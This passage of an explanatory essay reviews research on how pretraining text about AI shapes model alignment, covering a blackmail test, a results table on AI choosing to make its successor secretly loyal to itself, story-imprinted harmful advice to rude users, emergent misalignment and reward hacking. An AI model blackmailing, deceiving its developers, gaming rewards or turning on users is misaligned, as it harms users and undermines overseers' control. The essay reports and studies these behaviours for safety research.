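The stories alone also don't explain why every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 directly on situations similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5, so Sonnet's good score partly reflected that training.

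### Pretraining models on different texts about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the missing experiment. It compared models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Each model learned from about 550 billion tokens of text. One was given ordinary web text, and another was given similar text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Others were given ordinary text plus invented documents, making up about 1% of the total, in which AI behaved either badly or well.

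The researchers then gave the models thousands of situations with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The first and third columns of figures are for situations that the invented documents also covered, and the second is for situations they did not cover.

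| Text about AI in pretraining | Covered situations | Other situations | Covered situations, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Extra text about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Extra text about AI behaving badly, only at the very end | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Extra text about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% | 13% |

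Extra text about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect when the researchers added it throughout pretraining. It reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and the improvement extended to situations that the documents didn't cover. Post-training narrowed the gap with the ordinary model from 36 percentage points to 22.

Removing text about AI also helped, which is direct evidence that some of what people write about AI can make a model worse. But the size of this effect is uncertain. The researchers asked each question with the answers in both orders, so a model that always chose the first answer would score 50%. The model trained on ordinary text had the strongest bias towards one position, and this bias may account for part of its 45% score.

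The results for bad examples are harder to interpret. When the researchers spread them throughout pretraining, misaligned choices rose only from 45% to 51%, and after post-training this model did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct later. But when the bad examples came at the very end of pretraining, the harm was much greater and post-training did not remove it. Nobody has fully explained why timing seems to matter so much.

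### Which of the texts were fiction

Tice and colleagues' main results cover fiction and nonfiction together. The invented documents included science-fiction passages and film plot summaries, but also research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and textbook chapters. The filter removed ordinary discussion of AI as well as text about characters such as HAL. A model might have learned as much from a dry article about power-seeking AI as from a story.

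A separate experiment used only fiction. The researchers rewrote public-domain books to include a good AI, giving Huckleberry Finn, for instance, a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. They also produced 28,872 stories about an invented kind of being with an admirable character. Neither set worked nearly as well as the documents written for particular situations.

One possible reason is that those documents closely resembled the test questions. Much of a story is also scenery, plot and other characters. The models may have been too small to apply a lesson from a gentle adventure to a decision about deceiving their developers.

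Anthropic's stories may have worked better because its models are more capable, or because the stories focus on an AI's reasons for what it does. The good AI is a minor character in many of Tice's stories. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features matter, and that any stories about kind and ethical AI might be enough.

### Other experiments and mixed results

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, provide independent evidence that early training has lasting effects. They inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of the documents used to pretrain a model. The comments were based on a written set of values and typically reflected on the preceding passage in the voice of a well-behaved assistant. The resulting model made better choices in moral dilemmas unlike anything in its training.

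When the same comments appeared only at the end of pretraining, the model's choices in the dilemmas didn't improve. Tice and colleagues found that late additions could work very well, so the two studies' findings on timing conflict. The studies used different texts and tests, and Minder's comments weren't fiction. Neither study establishes exactly when developers should add good examples.

Stories can affect a model even when they contain no AI. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people asking for advice. In 100 of them, a previously helpful adviser gave subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations with rude users and in none with polite users. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

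The same study tested which characters influence a model most. In one set of stories, helpful people talked about bees whenever someone told them not to do something. In another, dismissive people talked about crows. After training on both sets, the model Kimi-K2.6 copied the helpful characters' habit in about half of the test conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about a tenth. It was apparently more likely to copy characters that resembled a helpful assistant.

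If pretraining works the same way, a courteous assistant that turns on its crew, like HAL in *2001*, could be a worse influence on a model than an obvious monster like Skynet, which hardly speaks. This is only a guess about films and novels, because *Story Imprinting* tested brief additional training on very simple stories.

A model can also start producing villain-like statements without training on any new stories. Quanta Magazine describes an experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security flaws. One model's output then included the statement "AIs should rule the world". This effect, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces much broader bad behaviour, is called emergent misalignment. The training code contained no statements about ruling the world, so the output may have drawn on villains in the model's pretraining text.

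*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) offers some support for that idea, but also shows that training on bad text doesn't always make a model misaligned. Further training on human-written documents linked to such a persona did not reliably misalign Google's Gemma models. Training on questions and answers that a model had generated from the same documents did, and up to about 10% of one model's answers were misaligned. One interpretation is that the persona already existed and the questions and answers connected it to the assistant.

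Training a model on documents meant to improve its behaviour doesn't solve every problem. For *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers created about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, as compatible with good behaviour. They hoped a model trained on these documents would still behave well in other respects after learning to cheat in this way, but it didn't. Tice and colleagues also failed to prevent emergent misalignment with their examples of AI behaving well. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

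### Who is responsible for the training text

*Deconstruct* (2026), an online critique of the language in Anthropic's post, argues that even if Claude learned blackmail from science fiction, blaming the writers hides a human choice. People at the company decided to train on those stories, but the post describes the result in terms of what the model expects and how it interprets a scene.

The objection is stronger against the headlines than against the research. Kutasov and colleagues' main conclusion is that Anthropic's safety training had gaps, which is an admission of a mistake by the developer. The headlines mention the evil robots but omit this conclusion. Readers may therefore think that Anthropic discovered a problem with literature rather than fixed a problem with its training.

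Writers have particular reason to resent the shift, since many never agreed to have their work used for training. According to IFLScience, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who said the company used their books without permission or payment. A novelist who wrote about a murderous computer in 1985 could hardly have known that the book might one day help to train an AI model. Developers know what they are building, can test it before release and can change its training when it misbehaves.

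### Whether writers should change what they write

The best argument for changing the stories is that small amounts of text can affect how a model behaves. In *Story Imprinting*, fewer than 2% of the stories showed the harmful behaviour, and Tice and colleagues' bad examples made up about 1% of the pretraining data. Today's stories will probably end up in the training data of future models. Hopeful stories might also be worth writing for human readers, since the students interviewed in Budapest found good futures with AI much harder to imagine than bad ones.

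One writer adds very little to a model's training data. A novel of 100,000 words comes to perhaps 130,000 tokens, so the 5.5 billion tokens of bad examples in Tice's experiment equal about 42,000 novels. A famous story adds more, because people summarise it, argue about it and joke about it online, but its author can't control what they write.

Developers can do far more than writers to change what models learn from stories about AI, because they can filter out stories or generate as many good examples as they need. Tice and colleagues used language models to generate almost 15 million documents for their experiments, which counts against The Next Web's worry that the internet produces stories about evil AI faster than Anthropic can write good ones. Adding good examples also worked better than removing bad ones, so developers don't need to wait for writers to tell more positive stories.

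Asking people to stop writing about dangerous AI would also silence useful warnings. If the danger is real, people need to be able to discuss it, even in text that models will later learn from. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* responds to critics who say that publishing scenarios about misaligned AI could help bring them about. It acknowledges that a model might treat killing all humans as the natural way to continue such a story, but says that both theory and evidence leave the group fairly unconcerned.

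*Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition*, a forum post named after the idea that some beliefs make themselves come true, tentatively suggests leaving Skynet and Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" out of pretraining but keeping serious arguments about why AI might seek power. Its author also expects many deliberately positive stories to be naive, because a realistic good future with AI is hard to imagine.

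That compromise puts the work on developers, which seems right. Removing evil computers from fiction wouldn't be enough to make it safe for models, because models also learn from human characters. Writers would also have to leave out helpful people who turn spiteful, and most novels would lose much of their material.

Writers who still want to set models a good example can keep conflict in their stories. Many of Tice's documents show an AI that considers doing something harmful and explain why it decides not to. *Murderbot* already comes close to this, with a robot that could kill its clients but keeps protecting them.
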